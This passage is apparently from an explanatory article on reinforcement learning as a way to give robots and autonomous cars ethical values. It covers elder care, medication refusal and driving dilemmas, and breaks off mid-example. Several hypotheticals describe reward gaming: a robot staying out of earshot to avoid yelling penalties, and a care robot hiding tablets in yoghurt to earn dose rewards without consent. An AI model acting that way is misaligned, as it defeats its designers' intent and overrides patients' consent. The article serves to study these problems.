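# Reinforcement learning as a way to give autonomous agents human values: the reasons from machine ethics and AI safety

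## How an agent learns from reward, and what it means to encode a value

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program or robot by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to act in the way that collects the most reward over time. Engineers have used RL to teach programs to play games and robots to walk. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also proposed it as a way to give machines human values. They argue that autonomous agents (programs or robots that observe their surroundings and choose their own actions) will work in the care of old people, in personal services and on the roads. These agents can harm people, and their designers cannot write down in advance what they should do in every situation. An RL agent learns its behaviour from its rewards, so designers may be able to teach it to behave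 ethically by rewarding ethical behaviour.

Two research communities have taken up this idea. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically towards people and other machines. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argued that such machines need to represent ethical principles explicitly. They described an early system that worked out a principle from examples of correct ethical judgments in a limited domain, then used it to guide its behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, write that methods based on formal logic came to dominate the field and that the use of RL is a recent trend.

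AI safety began from a different worry, that poor design would cause accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term for the work of reducing such accidents. In one of its examples, a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. A vase of water stands in the way, and because the reward leaves out the vase, the robot will probably knock it over, though the designer never intended this.

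Researchers in machine ethics and AI safety both use the term value alignment for making an agent's behaviour accord with human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions vary widely, are often shallow, and are sometimes missing. Researchers pursue alignment mainly because they worry about autonomy, since a more autonomous agent gets into more situations that nobody foresaw. The review defines alignment as a continuing process between people and agents, in which different groups' values conflict and someone has to balance them. Work on ethical rewards mostly uses a narrower sense, in which the designer chooses a value before training and the agent counts as aligned if the behaviour it learns accords with that value.

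Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical question, how to encode values in an agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative question, which values to encode. He doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part now and load in whatever values people agree on later. RL trains an agent to maximise total reward, and utilitarianism similarly judges actions by the total happiness they produce. Moral theories built on rights rule out certain acts however much good they would do, and it is less obvious how to train an agent to respect rights by maximising reward. The choice of RL may therefore already favour some values over others. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that in most papers researchers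 did not state explicitly what ethics they were trying to implement.

### A robot, a box and a vase

We can work through the vase example with invented numbers. A household robot has to carry a box across a room. The straight route takes one step but knocks over the vase, while the route around the edge takes two steps and avoids it.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. This example has three states, in which the robot is at the start, at the side of the room, or at the far wall, where the task ends. At the start it can choose between two actions, "straight" and "around". At the side it has only one, "onward". The reward function is the rule that gives a number to each action in each state. Here the robot earns 10 for the step that delivers the box and 0 for any other. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For this robot, the only choice is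 whether to go straight or around.

The standard model of an RL problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Every action in the example has a certain outcome, but outcomes in an MDP can also be random. For example, the robot might only sometimes squeeze past the vase. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. As Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook, this requires the state to include everything about the past that still makes a difference. If a designer wants a robot to keep its promises, for instance, the state has to record which promises it has made.

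The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole future, with later rewards usually counting for less. The sum it tries to maximise from time *t* onwards is the discounted return:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

R(t+1) is the next reward, R(t+2) is the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and when it is close to 1, the agent gives distant rewards almost full weight.

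Suppose γ is 0.9. Going straight earns 10 on the first step. Going around earns 0 on the first step and 10 on the second, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best policy is to go straight, so a robot that learns perfectly will break the vase every time, and more training cannot fix this.

### Learning by trial and error

The robot does not know these totals when it starts. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a simple way of finding them. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action *a* in each state *s*. The number estimates the discounted return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the agent corrects one entry, using the rule that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give in this form:

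new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(s′)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the state it has reached, and "best Q(s′)" is the highest entry in the table among the actions available there. The learning rate α sets how much each new experience changes the old estimate.

Let α be 0.5 and let every entry start at 0. On its first trip the robot goes around. The first step earns nothing and leads to a state whose entry is still 0, so Q(start, around) stays at 0. The second step earns 10 and ends the task, so Q(side, onward) rises to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second trip the robot goes around again. The first step still earns nothing, but it now leads to a state with an entry of 5:

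new Q(start, around) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25

The reward for delivering the box has started to count towards the earlier decision that makes the delivery possible. If the robot keeps trying both routes, the entry for "around" settles at 9 and the entry for "straight" at 10.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct numbers with probability 1. The proof requires that rewards are bounded, that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and that the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly. The last condition is a problem for ethics, because a robot that learns this way has to break vases to find out that breaking them lowers its reward. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate safety problem. They write that a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

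The proof also depends on using a table. A robot in a real house would face far too many states to list, so designers usually replace the table with a neural network that estimates the numbers. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table. It is therefore much easier to prove that an agent will learn an ethical policy in a toy problem than in a real house.

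### Changing the reward

To save the vase, the designer can subtract 2 from the reward whenever the robot breaks it. Going straight now earns 8 and going around still earns 9, so the best policy is to go around. In this line of work, encoding a value means changing the reward so that the policy that earns the most is also the ethical one. Changing the reward is the most common approach. Vishwanath and colleagues list 22 papers that modify the reward function and eight that modify the policy, with a few papers on both lists.

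This approach rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. If that is right, the goal of behaving well can be expressed this way too. Knoks and Slavkovik reconstruct this reasoning and call it sensible, but they complain that researchers often leave it unclear what would make an agent's behaviour moral. They answer that morality needs a separate reward function, and that the moral policy is the one that scores best on that function alone. This test is useful, but a designer who works only with a combined number cannot apply it. In the example, a return of about 8 could come from breaking the vase or from a careful delivery that took three steps.

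The designer also has to reward the right thing. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding the goal itself rather than the steps that usually lead to it, since a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. But they also suggest that a can-collecting robot might receive a negative reward when somebody yells at it. Yelling is only a sign that something has gone wrong, so the robot could reduce this penalty by staying out of earshot.

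In the standard model, the reward function is part of the environment, outside the agent. Sutton and Barto put it there because it defines the task, which the agent must not be able to change at will. After training, the robot takes its policy into the house, or the table from which it reads its policy. At the start position, the table holds an 8 for "straight" and a 9 for "around", and nothing in the table refers to a vase or its owner.

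### Values, preferences and norms

RL researchers call the entries in the table "action values", but these are not moral values. A moral value is a principle about what is good and worth promoting, such as respect for other people's property. A preference is what somebody happens to like or choose. The robot's owner may be in a hurry and prefer the straight route, even though the vase belongs to a flatmate. Gabriel points out that people use "value" to stand for several different things, including instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, and that an agent aligned with one of these may not be aligned with another. Vishwanath and colleagues also found several experiments that seemed to have more to do with preferences than with ethics, including one in which a robot chef learns to cook meals its owner will like.

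A norm is a statement that an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden under given conditions, for example "do not break other people's things". Knoks and Slavkovik draw on philosophical work that separates judgments of good and bad from judgments of right and wrong. Things can be good or bad to different degrees, or neutral, whereas an action is either right or wrong. A reward is a number, so it represents degrees of goodness better than it represents prohibitions. To encode a prohibition, the designer has to set a penalty large enough to change the best policy. With a penalty of 0.5, going straight would earn 9.5 and the robot would still break the vase. The penalty's effect also depends on how likely the vase is to fall. If it fell only one time in ten, a penalty of 2 would lower the average reward by 0.2, and going straight would again be the best policy, at 9.8.

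The designer's work therefore has two steps. Reward specification turns ethical knowledge into a reward function, which here could give an ethical reward of −1 for breaking the vase and 0 for everything else. Ethical embedding combines this ethical reward with the individual reward, which the robot earns for its assigned task. The simplest method is to multiply the ethical reward by a number, the ethical weight, and add the result to the individual reward. Going straight then earns 10 minus the weight, so any weight above 1 makes the robot go around the vase. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for encoding several moral values at once. Other researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from people's behaviour, so that nobody has to write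 it by hand.

Either step can fail even if the other is done correctly. With a weight of 0.5, the ethical reward correctly penalises breaking the vase, but the robot breaks it anyway. With a weight of 100, the robot will accept almost any delay to avoid breaking the vase, but it may still short out an electrical socket because the designer never thought to include sockets in the ethical reward. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption.

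## Elder care and personal service robots

Advocates of ethical rewards have cited *Ethics of Care and Robot Caregivers* (Barcaro, Mazzoleni and Virgili, 2018) to show that robots could do harm in elder care, and *Service Robots, Care Ethics, and Design* (van Wynsberghe, 2016) to show the same for personal services. Both papers raise serious worries about robots, but neither recommends reinforcement learning.

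### Care as a relationship

Barcaro and colleagues draw on the ethics of care, which starts from relationships and dependence rather than from general duties or good consequences. They distinguish curing, which is technical, from caring, in which one person notices what another needs and responds. Caring includes glances, hugs and silences. A robot could imitate a hug, but the old person would know that it was programmed. They write that care in the full sense "can be accomplished only through human behaviour, not in algorithms".

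Barcaro and colleagues' greatest fear is that old people will be alone with a machine and lose some of their dignity. They also point out that a robot can lift a frail person out of bed and into a wheelchair but cannot judge whether that person would do better to stay in bed and rest. They would leave that judgment to people, and want robots customised to each user that work alongside human carers and take over the tiring tasks. An RL researcher might instead see the judgment as something for the robot to learn. Barcaro and colleagues concede that a robot, which does not get tired or frustrated, would be better than a violent carer. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. They also set aside people whose dementia prevents them from making their own choices, although questions about refusal and consent are hardest for this group.

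Van Wynsberghe writes about service robots, which work outside factories doing jobs such as cleaning floors, delivering goods or reading bedtime stories. These robots will make decisions on people's behalf, sometimes while looking after children or old people. She proposes a design method in which an ethicist and the robot's engineers study how people do a task before the robot arrives, work out which values matter in it, compare the task with and without the robot, and recommend changes.

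The method applies only to what she calls a care practice, which meets somebody's need through a deliberate exchange between the giver and the receiver. A milking robot qualifies because the cow walks up to it to be milked, but a robot vacuum cleaner does not, because a floor cannot take part in an exchange. She looks for harm to that exchange, as when a robot waiter replaces the conversation between a waiter and a diner. One of her own designs, a robot that assists nurses, must wait for a deliberate cue from the nurse before continuing its task, which keeps the nurse involved.

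Van Wynsberghe says she is concerned with the ethics of designers, users, regulators and policy makers, and "not of the robots themselves", which she considers a subject for machine ethics. She also quotes the care theorist Joan Tronto's warning that an institution that presumes people's needs are fixed will probably do harm in trying to meet them. This is a problem for reward design, because the designer normally fixes the reward function before training. The reward can depend on a person's changing condition, but the designer has to decide in advance which changes will count.

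Related work also addresses questions that come before how a robot should behave. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, ask which care activities are suitable for robots. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, want designers to decide what they mean by "care" before they build software to provide it.

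### Contact, restraint, privacy and deception

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, give a longer list of harms. Old people might see fewer human beings, feel like objects, and lose privacy or liberty. Robots might deceive them or treat them like children. It is also unclear how far a confused person should be able to give a robot orders, for example whether a robot should obey someone who asks to be thrown off a balcony.

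Most of the evidence on human contact comes from studies that did not involve robots. Sharkey and Sharkey cite Saczynski and colleagues (2006), who studied 2,513 Japanese-American men and found more dementia among those whose social life had shrunk between midlife and old age. Wilson and colleagues (2007) followed 823 old people in Chicago over five years and found that the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Early dementia may itself make people withdraw, so these studies do not prove that isolation causes it, but they are a reason to worry about losing the cleaner who stops to chat or the nurse who sits with a patient and spoon-feeds her.

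An ethical reward can do little about the loss of human contact in elder care. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines?*, expect economic pressure on care homes to reduce this contact even if robots become good at the work. A robot may clean the floor politely and well, but residents still lose contact with the cleaner if a manager dismisses them. A designer could reward the robot for suggesting a phone call to a friend, but that would not change the manager's staffing decisions.

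Restraint is a better fit for RL because the robot itself chooses what to do. A robot that sees a woman climb onto a chair to reach a cupboard can do nothing, warn her, or gently hold her back. Sharkey and Sharkey see the appeal of a robot that stops someone from walking into heavy traffic, but they ask whether it should also take away fattening food, and they fear a slide towards "authoritarian robotics". They also doubt that robots can reliably tell which activities are dangerous.

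A robot could learn to protect some of its owner's privacy, for example by waiting at the bedroom door until it is invited in. But someone else has to decide who may watch its recordings, how long to keep them, and whether a family can consent on behalf of a parent who has forgotten that the robot is recording.

Sharkey and Sharkey report the Sparrows' view that robot pets help people only by deceiving them into thinking a relationship is possible. If that is right, rewarding a robot seal whenever its owner looks calmer might make things worse by training the robot to be more deceptive.

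One of the examples that Sharkey and Sharkey admire most is a flat that Orpwood and colleagues (2008) adapted for a man with dementia, using neither a robot nor RL. They first kept detailed records of his behaviour and talked to his daughter and care workers. The cooker and taps turned themselves off if he left them running, but he could override this. When he went near the front door at night, a recording of his daughter's voice encouraged him to go back to bed, and the system alerted staff only if he left. His sleep and continence improved. The experiment involved one person and a great deal of consultation, so it provides little evidence about how such a system would work for thousands of people.

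### The patient who refuses treatment

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a machine to make such ethical choices itself. They started with a common dilemma in medicine, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and a health worker has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The health worker has duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy, and here they conflict. The philosopher W. D. Ross called such duties prima facie, meaning each one binds us unless a stronger duty overrides it, but he gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) tried to learn such a procedure from examples. Their program, MedEthEx, advises health workers.

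For each case, an expert scores both actions on each duty, from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (greatest satisfaction). The dilemma has 18 possible cases on this scale, and the team trained the program on four. The table gives the score for trying again minus the score for accepting the refusal.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Right action |
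|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| A medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he wrongly believes he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is depressed and resigned to it | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

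If the health worker presses them, the religious patient loses 3 points of autonomy and the others lose 2, because only his decision counts as fully autonomous. A fully autonomous decision must rest on an adequate understanding of the situation and be free enough from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

MedEthEx learned from these cases by inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit every labelled example. It produced a set of alternative conditions, each with minimum scores. Under one condition, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 point better on preventing harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy, whatever its score for doing good. Trying again meets this condition in the chemotherapy case but not in the antibiotic case, where it is 3 points worse on autonomy. Together, the conditions mean that the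 health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or give up a large benefit.

The program received no rewards and did no trial and error. Anderson and colleagues chose logic partly because they thought that giving each duty a fixed weight could not express how the duties relate. Their own training cases bear this out. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be positive weights on preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, and suppose that the program recommends whichever action has the higher weighted total. To get the chemotherapy case right, it needs

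2h + 2b > 2a, so h + b > a.

To get the antibiotic case right, it needs

4h + 4b < 3a, so h + b < 0.75a.

No positive weights satisfy both. A designer who gave each duty its own reward and added the rewards with fixed weights would have the same problem. But a reward function can instead impose a much larger penalty for pressing a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous, provided the state records whether the refusal is fully autonomous.

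The evidence for the learned principle is thin. The correct answers came from the project's own ethicist and the published views of two bioethicists, and the test covers only 18 combinations of scores. MedEthEx also relies on people for much of the difficult judgment. The program computes the scores from a user's answers to questions about the patient, so a person still has to judge whether a refusal is really the patient's own.

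### From advice to a robot

The Andersons then put a version of the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot described in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. Nao finds the patient, brings the medicine and gives a reminder. An overseer, usually a doctor, tells it when the medicine is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, how much good the dose would do, and when that benefit would be lost. The robot updates its scores as time passes. It repeats the reminder when the principle favours it, and emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

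None of these inputs concerns the patient's reasons. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, and their wording of the robot's principle does not mention whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The robot would presumably send the same email whether a patient refused an antibiotic on religious grounds or because they believed a rumour. That may be acceptable for a robot that can only remind and report, but it would matter more for one that could take stronger action.

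They also sketched EthEl, a more complete elder care robot that would use the same approach to choose among many tasks. It would charge its battery when nobody needed it, offer to fetch drinks, and stop its current task to find a nurse if a resident was in distress. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe a principle-driven care robot, in simulation and as a physical machine. By then, according to a feature in the Great Bend Tribune, the number of duties had grown from three to seven, including honouring commitments and keeping the patient from staying immobile for too long.

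In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the learning method to other kinds of dilemma. Their program builds a principle through a dialogue with ethicists. If the ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction, and they have to find a morally relevant difference or use a finer scale. A designer who tunes a reward by hand gets no such warning. The Andersons also argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Their approach therefore suits medication reminders better than, for example, end-of-life disputes.

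### The same case with rewards

A patient's refusal to take a tablet is easy to model as a reward problem. In this example, with invented numbers, the robot receives a reward of 1 each time the patient takes a dose. The patient accepts with probability 0.6 after a single reminder and 0.9 if the robot nags, so these are also the average rewards. To protect the patient's autonomy, the designer subtracts a penalty *c* whenever the robot nags. Nagging now earns 0.9 − *c* on average, so the robot nags unless *c* is more than 0.3.

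This captures some of what matters in the Andersons' cases. If the tablet is a vitamin worth 0.1, nagging adds 0.03 to the average reward. If it is an antibiotic worth 100 because it may prevent a death, nagging adds 30. With *c* at 1, the robot stops bringing up the vitamin but keeps nagging about the antibiotic.

RL can also take account of later effects. Suppose the tablet is worth 1 again, and nagging annoys the patient so much that the chance of acceptance the next day falls from 0.6 to 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the expected return by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is more than the 0.3 that nagging gains today. The robot will learn to stop nagging even if the designer sets *c* to 0, but only because annoyed patients take fewer tablets. If the patient has dementia and forgets the argument overnight, the later loss disappears and the robot goes back to nagging, which leaves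 the most vulnerable patients unprotected.

The patient's reasons are missing too. With *c* at 1, the robot presses the religious patient to take the antibiotic, although the right answer in the training case was to accept his refusal. Raising *c* to 31 would make the robot accept it, but the robot would then also give up on a patient who refused the same antibiotic because of a false rumour. The designer needs a separate value of *c* for each kind of refusal. Building a robot that can recognise which kind it has met is much harder than adding those values.

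The reward also does not require consent, since the robot receives a reward of 1 however the patient comes to swallow the tablet. If the robot can crush the tablet into a yoghurt, it can earn nearly 1 every time without nagging anybody. The designer has to think of this possibility before they can penalise it.

Dignity is even harder to quantify. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a woman who visited her husband in hospital and found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A nurse told her not to worry, since the staff would have changed the sheets. A robot rewarded only for dry sheets would earn as much by changing them as by bringing the bottle. A designer could add a penalty for each minute a patient waits, which would have helped this man, but a robot could still respond promptly and humiliate him.

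Someone also has to choose the size of each reward and penalty. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a designer should penalize a medical drone by 10 rather than 50 for a minute's delay. They suggest taking the numbers from mathematical models that specialists already use, and in their simulations this worked better than rewards they had set by hand. A medical model might well supply the value of a dose, but it is difficult to see what model would supply the penalty for overriding a refusal.

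Finally, as with the vases, the robot would have to learn the probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 by trial and error, nagging some real patients and letting others go without their medicine.

### Robots and shopping assistants in the home

Many small questions of this sort come up in homes. The Great Bend Tribune asks whether a companion robot should share a child's secrets with the parents or with the robot's manufacturer, and what it should do if a child orders it to pour a hot drink on a younger sibling. Almost any sensible penalty for injury would settle the hot drink case. Whether to tell the parents depends on the child's age and what the child said. Whether to tell the manufacturer is mostly up to the company, which decides what data the robot sends.

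A robot or program that buys things for its user also has to respect other people's rights. *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ordering a pizza. The user should be free to decide whether to order one but not how much to pay for it, because the pizza has a listed price. A norm like this limits what the assistant may do, as does the requirement that a robot sent to buy something must not steal it.

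Dignum and colleagues mention RL as one way to teach a robot which actions are right or wrong. They also want robots to explain their choices, which they say most current learning algorithms cannot do in a meaningful way. They point out that a robot does not always have to make the moral decision, because a person can stay in control or the surroundings can rule out the wrong action. For example, if a shop's payment system refused any amount other than the listed price, it would hardly matter whether the robot assistant had learned to be honest about prices.

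### Care robots in use

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a companion robot for old people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it and uses large language models to talk to its user. It can keep track of medicines, tell a carer that the user feels unwell, and offer to set up a video call. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, report that New York State began a pilot in 2022 and Washington State began one in 2024. In 2026 Washington began to pay for ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

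The company's written code of ethics forbids ElliQ to pretend to be human or to use the relationship to sell its user extra products, and it limits how often ElliQ starts a conversation each day. ElliQ should encourage contact with other people. It should also avoid discussing medicines in front of a guest, which protects a kind of dignity that the tablet reward left out. It cannot get into the user's financial accounts, even if the user asks it to, which avoids the ethical problems of an assistant that spends money.

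According to Berlinger and colleagues, the developers drew up the code as problems arose, then turned it into internal guidance on the robot's character, including things it should never say or do. Safety controls set further limits. ElliQ also learns from conversations what its user wants and adjusts its suggestions to match. Reward may have played some part, because developers commonly use RL to train large language models. But the rules specific to elder care started as written principles, and Berlinger and colleagues do not say that the company derived them from an ethical reward.

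Their study analyzes the company's documents, and two of its seven authors work for the company. It shows what the developers intended, but not how ElliQ behaves in people's homes or whether its users are better off. They write that no longitudinal datasets yet exist on older people's use of AI tools, so the long-term effects are unknown.

The older trials of robot pets did measure outcomes, but they had weak comparisons. Kanamori and colleagues (2002) compared later sessions with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, to earlier ones, and found that old people felt less lonely and reported a better quality of life after regular sessions. Banks and colleagues (2008) compared visits from AIBO with visits from a real dog and with no visits in long-term care homes. Both dogs reduced loneliness by about the same amount. Sharkey and Sharkey object that almost anything might be better than having nothing to do,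 and that the researchers should have compared the robot with a person who sat and chatted. They add that novelty wears off. The director of one Japanese care home said that residents lost interest in a talking robot after about a month, and that stuffed animals were more popular.

None of these trials tested whether a robot made good ethical choices. To test this when patients refuse medicine, researchers would need to record how often the robot pressed patients who had good reasons to refuse, and how often it gave up on patients who had misunderstood. Counting doses taken would not be enough, because a robot that pressed every patient until they gave in would score best.

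## Automated driving

Advocates of ethical rewards have cited the philosopher Patrick Lin, who argues that the people who program an automated car take on a responsibility that a driver never had. A driver who is startled by a deer, swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family would probably not be prosecuted for that alone, because the driver had only a second or two to react and meant no harm. A programmer can spend a year thinking about what a car should do in the same situation. If the programmer foresaw a death, it begins to look like premeditated killing, and if not, the failure to foresee it may be gross negligence. Lin concludes that programmers have to do better than a driver's reflexes, even where a frightened person would have done exactly what the car does.

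Lin argues that a car cannot always avoid such choices by braking or by handing control back to the person inside. He points out that hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with a truck close behind. He also cites simulator experiments suggesting that people who have been reading or napping may need up to 40 seconds to work out what is happening around them, whereas a typical accident allows one or two.

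In one of Lin's cases, your car is on a narrow cliff road when a school bus with 28 children comes round the corner, partly in your lane. The car can hit the bus or drive off the cliff, which will certainly kill you. A collision would endanger 30 people, including you and the bus driver. If each has a one in three chance of dying, it would kill ten people on average, so a car that minimises deaths drives off the cliff. Lin objects that, although you might have chosen that yourself, the car would do it without your consent, and perhaps without your ever having known that it could.

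In another case, your car is waiting for children to cross the road when it detects a truck about to hit it from behind. It moves out of the way, and the truck runs into the children. Avoiding a rear-end collision is nearly always right, and a car rewarded for avoiding damage to itself would learn this manoeuvre. Lin also imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the car minimises injury, it will aim for the one with the helmet, who is then hit because they took a precaution.

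Lin points out that scientists cannot discover how bad each of these outcomes is, so people have to choose the numbers that a program compares. He wants the industry to discuss its choices openly and explain them before anybody gets hurt. He does not recommend a particular way to train a car.

### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Lin's best-known cases are dilemmas in which the car will hurt somebody whatever it does. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, object that focusing on such rare cases can distract from the choices a car makes all day, such as how much distance to keep and when to yield to a pedestrian. These choices also matter ethically, because they divide risk between people. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room gets closer to oncoming traffic. It shifts some risk from the cyclist to its own passengers and the oncoming drivers, and it may do this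 thousands of times without hitting anyone.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, had already answered this sort of objection. Nobody knows how often dilemmas happen, because drivers who die in crashes cannot report them and survivors may not have realised they had a choice. However rare dilemmas are, people still need to agree beforehand on what a car should do in one.

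This is a good reason to have an answer ready, but it does not show that designers should start from dilemmas. In real traffic, a car will usually have only rough probabilities that one path would kill three people and another would kill one. A method that handles probabilities also covers the dilemma, as the special case in which the outcomes are certain. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) reports that a European Commission expert group also treated dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management.

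### Asking the public

The Moral Machine is a website that Awad and colleagues launched in June 2016. It shows visitors a driverless car that is about to kill someone and asks whether the car should stay on course or swerve. Each session has 13 dilemmas, which vary the number of people and their age, sex, fitness and social status. They also vary whether the victims are humans or pets, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Because the website varied these features independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

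"The Moral Machine experiment" collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in unavoidable crashes. Participants' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Participants cared much less about whether the car swerved or stayed on course.

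The researchers then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents, and found three broad groups. The Western group includes North America and much of Europe. People in the Eastern group, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. People in the Southern group, which consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence, had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

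A designer could fit a reward function to these votes, but there are several reasons not to. The visitors were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies want. The scenarios also assume that the car knows exactly who everyone is and who will die. Even a perfect survey would record preferences, which need not be moral values. Visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people, so a car trained on these votes would receive a smaller penalty for killing a homeless person than for killing an executive. The preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with more economic inequality.

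People may also want something different for themselves than for everybody else. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), which found that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them no matter what. Awad and colleagues argue that designers need to know what the public thinks, because people may refuse to buy driverless cars, or to tolerate them on the roads, if they find the cars' ethics unacceptable. They do not claim that the majority should decide.

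### The German rules

Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers and others to work out ethical rules for these cars. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, some of which conflict with the votes on the Moral Machine. In an unavoidable accident, a car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, which rules out the voters' preference for sparing children. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child under such a rule.

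The commission agrees with the public that human life comes before animals and property. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One way to reconcile these statements is to distinguish between picking a victim during an accident and adopting a policy before anyone knows who the victims will be. The commission also says that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved in it.

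According to the commission, nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the commission member Christoph Lütge, includes the line "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Lin's argument suggests that they cannot entirely avoid it. Even a car that always brakes in a straight line follows a decision somebody made in advance, and that decision will sometimes determine who dies. The German rules limit what the programmer may take into account.

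The commission focuses mostly on preventing dilemmas. It wants cars to drive defensively and to minimize the risk to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The commission would license automated driving only if it promised to do less harm than human driving. It would also allow systems that keep learning while in use, provided they make driving safer and do not undermine the other rules.

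A car trained by RL can violate the ban on using age even if the designer leaves age out of the state, because a neural network that learns from camera images can still respond to height or walking speed, which vary with age. The designer would have to test for this after training.

### Turning risk into a number

Geisslinger and colleagues define the risk to a road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

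risk = p × H

H runs from 0, for no injury, to 1, for the worst possible injury. They estimate it from US crash records, using a curve that rises with the person's change in speed. That change depends heavily on mass. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 50 × 1,500/1,590, or about 47 km/h, and the car's speed changes by about 3 km/h. The estimate ignores age and sex, in line with the German rules.

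The car then has to combine the risks to different people. One term in Geisslinger and colleagues' formula is the average risk, and another penalizes unequal risks by adding the average difference in risk between each pair of people. A third term is the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely. The formula also gives somewhat less weight to risks that people are responsible for creating, for example by breaking traffic rules. A designer chooses a weight for each consideration.

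The following example uses invented numbers to show how much can depend on these weights. An automated car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The automated car can pass close to the cyclist or pass wide, near the centre line. In 100,000 overtakes, passing close leads to 50 collisions with the cyclist and 20 head-on collisions, while passing wide leads to 25 and 50. The harm is 0.8 for a cyclist who is hit, and 0.5 each for the passenger and the oncoming driver in a head-on collision. The table gives the risks per 100,000 overtakes.

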